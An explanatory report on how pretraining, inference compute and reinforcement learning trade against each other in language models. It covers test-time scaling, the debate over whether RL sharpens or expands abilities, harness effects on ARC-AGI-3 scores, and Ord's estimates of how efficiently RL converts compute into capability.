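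The results also depended on problem difficulty. Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. In the two easiest groups, more beam search lowered accuracy. In the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. In the hardest group, no method made much progress.

They also fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers. Accuracy improved with more revisions, but the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among its answers. Revisions alone worked best on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. They could roughly match best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the samples by choosing the method according to difficulty, not counting the compute used to estimate that difficulty.

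### Using inference in place of a larger model

Snell and colleagues then compared this model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute for pretraining and inference. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and both train on the same number of tokens, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

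M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)

where D_pretrain and D_inference are the numbers of tokens the developer expects to use in pretraining and inference. The first term is the amount the smaller model saves each time it runs, and the second is its saving in pretraining, spread over all the answers.

For M = 14, a developer who expects 0.16 inference tokens for every pretraining token can give the smaller model about 258 times as much inference compute. The factor falls to about 63 at 0.79 inference tokens per pretraining token and to about 16 at 22, because the pretraining saving is spread over more answers.

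The smaller model with extra inference compute generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when the developer expected little use, while the larger model generally did better on the hardest problems and under heavy use. Snell and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one. Their results may understate the value of pretraining, since they made the larger model bigger without training it on more data.

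*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) extended the result to a much wider gap in size, reporting that a 1-billion-parameter model with a well-chosen search beat a 405-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems. The best search depended on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Ranked by loss alone, the larger model would almost certainly have come first, so a forecaster would also have needed to know how much search each model used.

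For language models, converting inference compute to pretraining compute at a fixed rate is hard to defend, because the same amount of inference can replace a great deal of pretraining on problems the model sometimes solves but almost none on problems it never solves.

### Pretraining a model for repeated sampling

So far, the developer has pretrained the model and then decided how to run it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked how the developer should pretrain a model that users will sample many times. They added a term for the number of samples, k, to the Chinchilla law:

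L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

Here L is the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a particular task, not the pretraining loss. When k = 1, the last term is a constant, so the formula has the same form as the Chinchilla law.

Each sample takes about 2N operations per token, so an inference budget C_inf allows k = C_inf/(2N) samples. Substituting this turns the last term into G × (2N/C_inf)^g, which grows with N. This puts larger models at a disadvantage because they can take fewer samples. The best choice for a fixed training budget therefore shifts to a smaller model trained on more tokens.

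Roberts and colleagues fitted this law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under a second law, which predicted pass@k directly, the optimal models were even smaller. The team also pretrained 21 small models for much longer than is optimal under the Chinchilla law. On all eight tasks, the best of these beat the best conventional model with the same training and inference budgets.

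On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best small model, with 37 million parameters, had a pass@k of 49.9%, while the best conventional model, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3%. By the 6ND rule, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens and the larger one on about 9.4 billion. The inference budget allowed about 27 samples from the small model and two from the larger one.

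This weakens the step from compute to loss. The published Chinchilla constants predict a pretraining loss of about 3.10 for the small model and 2.82 for the larger one, though again only the order means much. Both models used the same training compute, and the one with the higher predicted loss scored much better. If a developer followed this advice, a forecaster who assumed the usual 20 tokens per parameter would predict too low a loss. The forecaster would also be wrong to conclude from a higher loss that the model was less useful.

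These were very small models on simple tasks, and some scores were tiny: on one science test, the small model reached 0.14% and the conventional one 0.07%. Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker, and small models would gain less if users had to rely on voting. The advantage survived fine-tuning, though the best models were then somewhat less extreme. The team did not test RL. Google has already gone far beyond the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, training its 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter.

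### Separating better training from longer answers

In reasoning models, RL and inference compute rise together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) separates them by comparing models at the same output length. Like Epoch AI, Ord uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumes that they differ only in reasoning training.

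Ord plots the newer model's score against the logarithm of its output length at several thinking budgets and draws a line through the points. He then uses the line to estimate the newer model's score at the older model's output length. The difference between that estimate and the older model's score is the gain from training when output length is held equal, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer output.

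| Test | Gain at the old output length (points) | Gain from longer output (points) | Share from longer output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the newer model's longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ord stresses that users pay for the extra tokens every time they run the model, whereas a developer pays for training once. Falling token prices can offset some of the cost, but a model that needs 30 times as many tokens is still much more expensive to run than one that doesn't.

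Comparing answers of equal length avoids the bias in Epoch AI's roughly equal split, which counted some of the gain from longer answers as a gain from training. But Ord's method covers one pair of models and depends on the accuracy of a straight line, which he acknowledges cannot be right near 0% or 100%. He says the gain from training is still substantially smaller with an S-shaped curve. If the newer model's base was also better, part of the gain at fixed length came from pretraining, and RL contributed even less.

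### Training that makes longer answers useful

The main objection to this decomposition is that training makes long reasoning productive, so the share credited to each depends on which we add first. Suppose the older model scores 50% with short answers and would score 53% if made to write 30 times as much. The newer model scores 56% with short answers and 84% with long ones. If we add training first, training contributes 6 points and length contributes 28. If we add length first, length contributes 3 points and training contributes 31. Longer output therefore accounts for 82% of the gain in the first order and 9% in the second.

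DeepSeek's tests suggest that a model without reasoning training would gain little from more inference compute, since voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about four points. Voting differs from long reasoning, but it also uses a lot of inference compute.

Ord accepts that RL teaches models to use longer chains of thought. His figures show that the newer model would not be much better if users could not afford longer answers. They are a poor guide to how much capability would remain if developers stopped doing RL. Most of the gain requires both RL and longer chains of thought, so a forecaster cannot project the two contributions separately and add them.

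The division between gains from training and gains from inference can also change over time. Snell and colleagues expected developers to train base models on the outputs of compute-intensive search, so that later models could produce similar answers directly. If this works, training will provide gains that at first required longer output.

Models have also improved without visible reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. The team stopped the models from writing out reasoning before answering and estimated each one's time horizon, which is how long a person would take on tasks the model gets right half the time. The frontier models' horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5.

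Longer reasoning cannot explain this growth. Some of it probably comes from pretraining and some from later training, but the trend doesn't separate them. Time horizons measured with and without reasoning grew at similar rates before GPT-4, but since then those measured with reasoning have grown about twice as fast. This fits the idea that progress is slower at low inference compute and faster at high inference compute. A bridge from pretraining loss to capability fitted to models that answer immediately could still work for that use while increasingly underestimating the best available performance.

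### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that even stating a budget may not be enough. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts the record when it gets long.

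| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate total cost, Standard harness | Approximate total cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
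| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses were 62.7% and 99.9%, and the higher score cost less, so the difference is not evidence that Astra improves when users spend more. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Astra probably scored higher because it could build on its earlier thinking.

OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in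 higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support this finding.

The reasoning setting is also a poor measure of inference compute. With the Standard harness, maximum reasoning gave the best score at the lowest total cost, probably because Astra made better decisions and wasted fewer turns. Runs with reasoning set to "none" still used inference compute, since Astra had to process and respond to every turn, and they were the most expensive with either harness.

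A curve over spending therefore describes a model run in a particular way. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Forecasters could reasonably use either, but they need to use the same one throughout. The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, or about 55 of the 92 points in the popular comparison.

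## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out existing ones

Repeated sampling also lets researchers study how much of a reasoning model's skill its base model already had. If RL only makes a base model's rare successes common, forecasters can still link pretraining loss to capability by measuring coverage, the share of problems that the base model solves at least once in many tries. In that case, coverage is the upper limit on the share that RL could teach the model to solve in one try. If RL creates abilities that the base model lacked, pretraining sets no fixed limit, and forecasters also have to predict how far RL can go.

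The usual test compares pass@k before and after RL. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. With 32 tries at each problem, however, the base model's pass@32 is 1 − 0.9^32 ≈ 97%, while the RL-trained model's is 50%. The base model scores higher with seven or more tries.

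Researchers call it sharpening when pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k stays flat or falls. Expansion means that pass@k at large k rises too.

### Base models that catch up at large k

The main evidence that RL draws out existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models with versions that other groups had trained further with RL. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school problems to AIME 2024. They also tested programming and questions about images. They took between 128 and 1,024 samples per problem, depending on the benchmark.

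The RL-trained models did better with one try, but as the number of tries (k) grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its RL-trained version. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tests.

RL also added almost nothing to the list of problems a model could solve. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of 51 programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL and 20 after, and only one of the 20 was new.

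Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The team read each model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, those it got right in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, and the RL-trained model for four of six. In programming tasks, incorrect code is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves, using RL on 2,000 competition problems. They tested the model on those problems and on 821 new ones.

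| RL steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. The team tried six, and none brought pass@1 on the new problems within 40 points of the base model's pass@256. They treat that pass@256 as an approximate upper bound and conclude that RL had used only part of the base model's potential.

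Distillation did exceed the bound. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. The bound therefore applies to models that learn from their own attempts, and a developer with access to a stronger model's solutions can raise it.

### Sampling settings and overtraining

These results are stronger evidence against the claim that RL adds abilities than for the claim that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. After 150 steps, pass@256 on the new problems had fallen by less than a point, and on a separate set of 500 problems, all six algorithms slightly raised it. The larger decline came later. By step 450, the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones. Some of the narrowing may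 therefore come from overtraining on a small set rather than from RL itself.

The sampling settings may exaggerate the narrowing too. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which favors likely tokens, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 95%. If a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, that temperature cuts the second to about 2.5%, and the top-p rule then removes it. A model that RL has made more confident loses more of its alternatives, and no number of tries can recover them. The team partly checked for this by raising the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. That helped slightly, but the RL-trained model still fell behind.

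They also argue that the base model could already have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measure this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on a given text. On two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's solutions had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's own most likely answers. But a solution can have low perplexity even if the base model would almost never write it, because averaging over tokens can hide one unlikely but decisive step. If the base model takes the right step once in 10,000 tries, the token for that step has a loss of 9.2 nats. Averaged over a 1,000-token solution, that adds 0.0092 nats per token and raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

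### Learning to combine skills

Critics of the sharpening view looked for tasks that base models had not practiced. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, created functions that transform strings of letters and defined a skill as the ability to work out a function's output. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, g(f("abc")) is "ccbbaa". A model first learned the individual functions through next-token prediction. RL on problems that combined two functions then taught it to solve combinations it had not seen, including longer chains. Next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

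The skill of combining functions also transferred to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's individual skills. In their summary of the work, Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained with RL on single functions became very good at those functions but could not combine them. They argue that the gap in pass@k shrinks only on tasks where the base model already does well given many tries.

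*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, fits the finding about single skills. After RL on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each but almost always failed problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new kind of solution, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although training on combined tasks improves the individual skills too.

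Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills without earlier examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when supervised fine-tuning had included two-part chains. It brought no improvement after fine-tuning without chains, even though the model could solve each part. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because RL in this experiment started with chains of at least three parts. A model with no practice at chaining would rarely complete these by chance, so it would have received almost no reward.

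Longer problems also differ from shorter ones in structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model must reach a target by combining given numbers. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 40, one solution is (3 + 5) × (7 − 2). After RL, models handled more numbers than they had trained on and used arrangements of operations they had not seen. They learned balanced arrangements, such as the one above, before long one-sided chains, and they remained unreliable on some one-sided forms. Pass@k measures only whether a model reached the target, so it would not have revealed these differences between arrangements.

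### Tasks that a model fails in every sample

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest case of RL going beyond measured coverage. Its tasks are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colors on a tape. The team invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries at each.

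Ordinary RL failed, because no attempt earned a reward. The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This produced some early progress, but it stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of the programs fully correct. The method that worked started with partial credit and then switched to a reward for complete success only. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%. (The name for such a sudden rise after a long plateau is grokking.)

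A forecaster who had measured pass@128 would have predicted that RL could not teach this task. But the model's initial chance of success may have been above zero. It failed all 12,800 attempts on the 100 test puzzles, which is consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%. RL also gave it far more chances to find a solution, with about 346,000 attempts over 450 steps (48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts per puzzle). Partial credit also gave the model information about failed programs that pass@k does not capture.

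The new skill had limits. In separate tests with programs that simulate bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar problems, though less well as complexity grew. They mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of insight, such as noticing that a ball's starting position makes its path repeat.

Sun and colleagues cite an earlier result, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), as evidence that RL can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that earlier evidence of this kind often came from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how RL found a new strategy. ProRL is therefore weaker evidence about the cause of a gain than an experiment on one new family of puzzles.

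### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data it used to pretrain its Qwen models, so experiments with them cannot show which skills RL added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. Each problem required a known number of arithmetic operations, between 2 and 10 in pretraining. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

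The team ran RL on problems of different lengths and then measured pass@128. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, the result depended on what the model had practiced in RL:

- RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length, and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gains reached 42%.
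- RL on the shortest problems, which the base model could already solve, taught it little.
- RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations also made little progress, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn from its attempts.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence". Developers can find it by looking for problems that the model usually fails on a single try but solves when given many tries.

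They also varied how many of the harder problems appeared in pretraining, while keeping RL the same. Including more of them always improved the final result, but RL added the most when the model could already partly solve them. When 20% of the pretraining data came from the hardest part of the range, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When pretraining included more of the hardest problems, the final scores were higher but RL added less. So a forecaster cannot assume that the gain from RL is constant, or that it always rises with the quality of the base model.

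In another experiment, the team tested how much exposure a model needs before RL can build on it. They set the same kinds of problem in two contexts, such as zoos and schools. The model saw problems of every length in the first context, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the second. When the second context made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skill to that context. At 1%, a share that would barely affect the pretraining loss, RL worked even on problems with 20 operations.

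### RL from early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, moved the experiment to ordinary text. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they tried RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school word problems from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched the usual sequence of SFT and then RL, without using any worked solutions. But RL was unreliable when it started from checkpoints between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens. Some of those runs didn't improve at all, and the reported scores exclude them.

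Direct RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which is expansion. When SFT came first, it produced a large gain in pass@32, and the RL that followed raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, which is sharpening. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a model that has studied solutions to the same problems has less left to discover, so RL mostly refines what it knows. They conclude that sharpening comes from the SFT stage rather than from RL.

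The base model's pass@k was a good predictor of its score after RL, and checkpoints with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k afterward. This supports using coverage to restore the link between pretraining loss and capability, even though RL expanded coverage in this experiment. The prediction only requires that better starting points lead to better results, so it can hold even if the base model's pass@k is not a ceiling.

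Direct RL compared less favorably with SFT on competition mathematics than on easier problems. A model with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the smaller model both before and after RL, but gained no more from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain from RL much larger. Under the Chinchilla law, more parameters and more data both lower the loss, but only the added data made RL more effective here, so a forecaster would need to know how a developer had lowered the loss.

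### Why the experiments disagree

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of tasks. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while the studies that found RL expanded a model's abilities used unfamiliar tasks. This explains some of the results well. On the set of 500 mathematics problems, the Qwen base model already had a pass@256 of 96.2%, so RL had almost no room to expand its coverage.

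It does not explain all of them. On the harder set of 821 problems, the same base model left 31% unsolved after 256 tries, and none of the six algorithms changed that share much. The model had room to improve, but its training problems may have been poorly suited to helping it do so. Many were probably so easy that training only made the model more reliable at solving them, and others so hard that it never received a reward.

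The explanation from Bansal and colleagues also doesn't fully account for the results of Yue and colleagues, who found sharpening in mathematics with models that went straight from pretraining to RL. Qwen's pretraining data may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect as SFT. The results may also differ because Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32 samples, whereas the base models in the other study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. With more samples, some of the expansion might have turned out to be sharpening.

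Longer training is not enough by itself to add abilities. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, coverage kept falling as RL continued. In the Manufactoria experiment, however, RL would have looked useless if training had stopped after 400 steps of the second stage. Extra steps seem to help when the problems are new and the model can still earn some reward, but they seem to narrow its coverage when it repeats familiar problems. Most runs in this debate were short by the standards of reasoning models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, compared with 450 in the main experiment on sharpening, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL could eventually extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

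### Success after a million tries

Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write any given 100-token solution about once in 10^500 tries. Its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 tries, which a developer could feasibly run. That is a reasonable answer for the problems they tested, but it means that whether a model has an ability depends on how many tries it is allowed.

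Both descriptions of RL can fit the same change. Suppose that a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If RL makes each step 95% reliable, the probability rises to 0.95^20 ≈ 36%. RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but pass@128 on the whole problem has risen from about 0.01% to nearly 100%, which would count as a new ability in any of these studies.

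For forecasting, the cost of a correct solution matters more than whether RL added the ability or drew it out. If a base model needs a million attempts of 1,000 tokens each to solve a problem, it uses a billion tokens, which cost $1,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Someone might pay that for an important proof that a computer can check, but not for routine work. An RL-trained model that succeeds a third of the time can therefore be useful where its base model is not, even if the base model could in principle have written every solution.

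The same reasoning limits how well coverage can restore the link between pretraining loss and capability. A base model's pass@k shows which problems it can start learning from. With a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 1.6% of the time, so learning is slow but possible. A developer who can run more attempts or give partial credit can start from lower coverage. Learning also changes which other problems the model can start learning from. In the word-problem experiments, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations made problems with 15 to 20 solvable, and a developer could then train on those.

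Coverage measured before RL therefore predicts the results of a short run on familiar kinds of problem more reliably than those of a long run in which the developer keeps adding harder problems. Pretraining still matters in a long run, because it determines how much RL the model needs and whether it has the basic skills at all, but no measurement of the base model at a fixed k shows how much the run will eventually improve it. These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so how much RL can improve the largest base models is still an open question.

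## How reinforcement learning compute trades against pretraining and inference

How far RL can take the largest models also depends on how much compute it needs. Forecasters who count RL separately need to estimate, for example, how much extra RL improves a model as much as ten times the pretraining compute, or ten times the tokens per answer. Ord, who credited longer answers with most of the early gains from reasoning training, has made the best-known estimates. He thinks RL takes a great deal of compute to add capability, and that it seemed to take little only because developers had started with almost no RL. If he is right, much of the gain since 2024 was a one-time boost that would take too much compute to repeat.

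### One reward per attempt

RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord measures the difference in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model gets a correct answer to learn from at every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. Chinchilla's predicted cross-entropy loss of 1.94 nats per token gives nearly the same number, 1.94/0.693 ≈ 2.8 bits.

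In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns anything, and the result is worth at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds 50% of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so Ord estimates that RL on such problems provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guesses that each attempt takes a million output tokens. On these figures, pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as many bits per token as RL on AIME problems, and at least 3 million times as many as RL on the software tasks.

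Developers now train on very long attempts. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows figures from one day of a production RL run at Microsoft AI. The median attempt took 7 minutes in mathematics and science and 93 minutes in software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. He thinks attempts of an hour or more probably use millions of tokens.

### What the bits are worth

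As Ord points out, the number of bits a model receives doesn't measure the value of what it learns. He notes that whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful to know, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is not. The Chinchilla law suggests that most of the bits in pretraining are of the less useful kind, because 1.69 of Chinchilla's 1.94 nats per token come from unpredictability that no model could remove. Only the remaining 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits, per token reflect anything the model could still learn, which cuts pretraining's advantage by a factor of about eight.

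RL can also provide more than one bit of information per attempt. In the Manufactoria experiment, partial credit helped the model when rewarding only full success gave it nothing to learn from. Ord accepts that graded rewards could help, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each.

*The sample efficiency black hole*, a 2026 essay, describes RL as a way of producing training data. The developer generates attempts until a checker finds good ones, then trains the model to predict them. On this view, the compute used on failed attempts is part of a search for good ones, and a correct solution can be a valuable training example even though the checker supplied only one bit. How much compute the search takes therefore depends on the model's coverage.

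Low information per token also doesn't explain why returns to RL would diminish quickly. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to teach the same thing, its curve of score against the logarithm of compute would lie further to the right but have the same slope. The slope would be lower only if that multiple grew as training went on. Longer answers could make it grow. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute grows as the square of the number of attempts, which halves the slope.

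Ord guesses that the shortage of information limits breadth more than depth. A model pretrained to write better code also learns about fashion and Chinese history, because its training text covers them. RL mainly improves the skills the developer chose to test. R1-Zero fits this account, since RL greatly raised its AIME score but barely raised its MMLU score. If this pattern holds generally, a high score on a targeted benchmark is weaker evidence about a model's other abilities than it was for GPT-4.

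### The exchange rate from OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* bases its exchange rate on two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. The horizontal axes had no numbers, but Ord read each as spanning a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute.

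The points lie close to straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so the comparison needs only their slopes:

- Inference: (80 − 20)/2 = 30 points per tenfold increase
- RL: (66 − 33)/2 = 16.5 points per tenfold increase

At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, RL needs about 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times the compute, to gain the same 60 points. Ord gives 10,000 because he judges the RL slope to be almost exactly half the inference slope, and at 15 points per tenfold increase, RL needs four increases. A difference of 1.5 points in the slope therefore more than doubles the answer. Fitting a logistic curve through the same two RL scores gives about 11,000. The charts support only a rough figure in the thousands, perhaps 10,000.

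As a rule of thumb, matching the gain from increasing inference compute by some factor requires increasing RL compute by the square of that factor. Using 10 times as much RL compute helps about as much as using 3 times as much inference compute, and 10,000 times as much RL compute helps about as much as 100 times as much inference compute.

Ord checked the rule against later OpenAI models. A chart from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold over the training of o1 and then o3. At that rate of 15.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take about 7,400 times the compute. He also found that o1 needed roughly three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as the rule predicts for a model with ten times the RL compute.

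The third check is weaker. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would be consistent with GPT-5 having had ten times as much RL as o3. But Ord infers that tenfold increase from the pattern, so the result cannot confirm it. Both comparisons between models also depend on the assumption that RL caused the whole difference, though the newer model may have had a better base model or better training data.

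### A million times the RL for one GPT generation

Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match one GPT generation, which is about a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Based on Jones's work on Hex and a study by Epoch AI, he treats a 100-fold increase in training compute as worth roughly a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, then squares 1,000 to get the RL figure.

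This is the least secure step in his argument. In Jones's experiments, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search, so 100 times the training compute would replace about 225 times the search. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million. The calculation also assumes that a rate measured partly on a board game holds for language models, and combines it with one measured mainly on competition mathematics.

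Ord's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. Epoch thought that reasoning methods had made tripling the post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the pretraining budget. On Ord's figures, matching the gain from tripling pretraining compute would take 27 times as much RL compute. Epoch's estimate concerned the first increases from a very small base, which may have been unusually productive, and neither estimate rests on much data.

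Scaling up RL adds little to total training compute while RL is small relative to pretraining. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute, or 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, the same step raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, or 5.5-fold. RL can therefore bring a large gain per operation at first, even if each tenfold increase brings a modest gain. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training for o1 used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77%, although part of that gain came from longer answers. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have reduced the loss by less than 0.004 nats under the published Chinchilla constants.

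Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a million-fold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would be impossible for the foreseeable future. He expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase, and then an end to cheap gains. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a version from the following month, allows for one or two jumps from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

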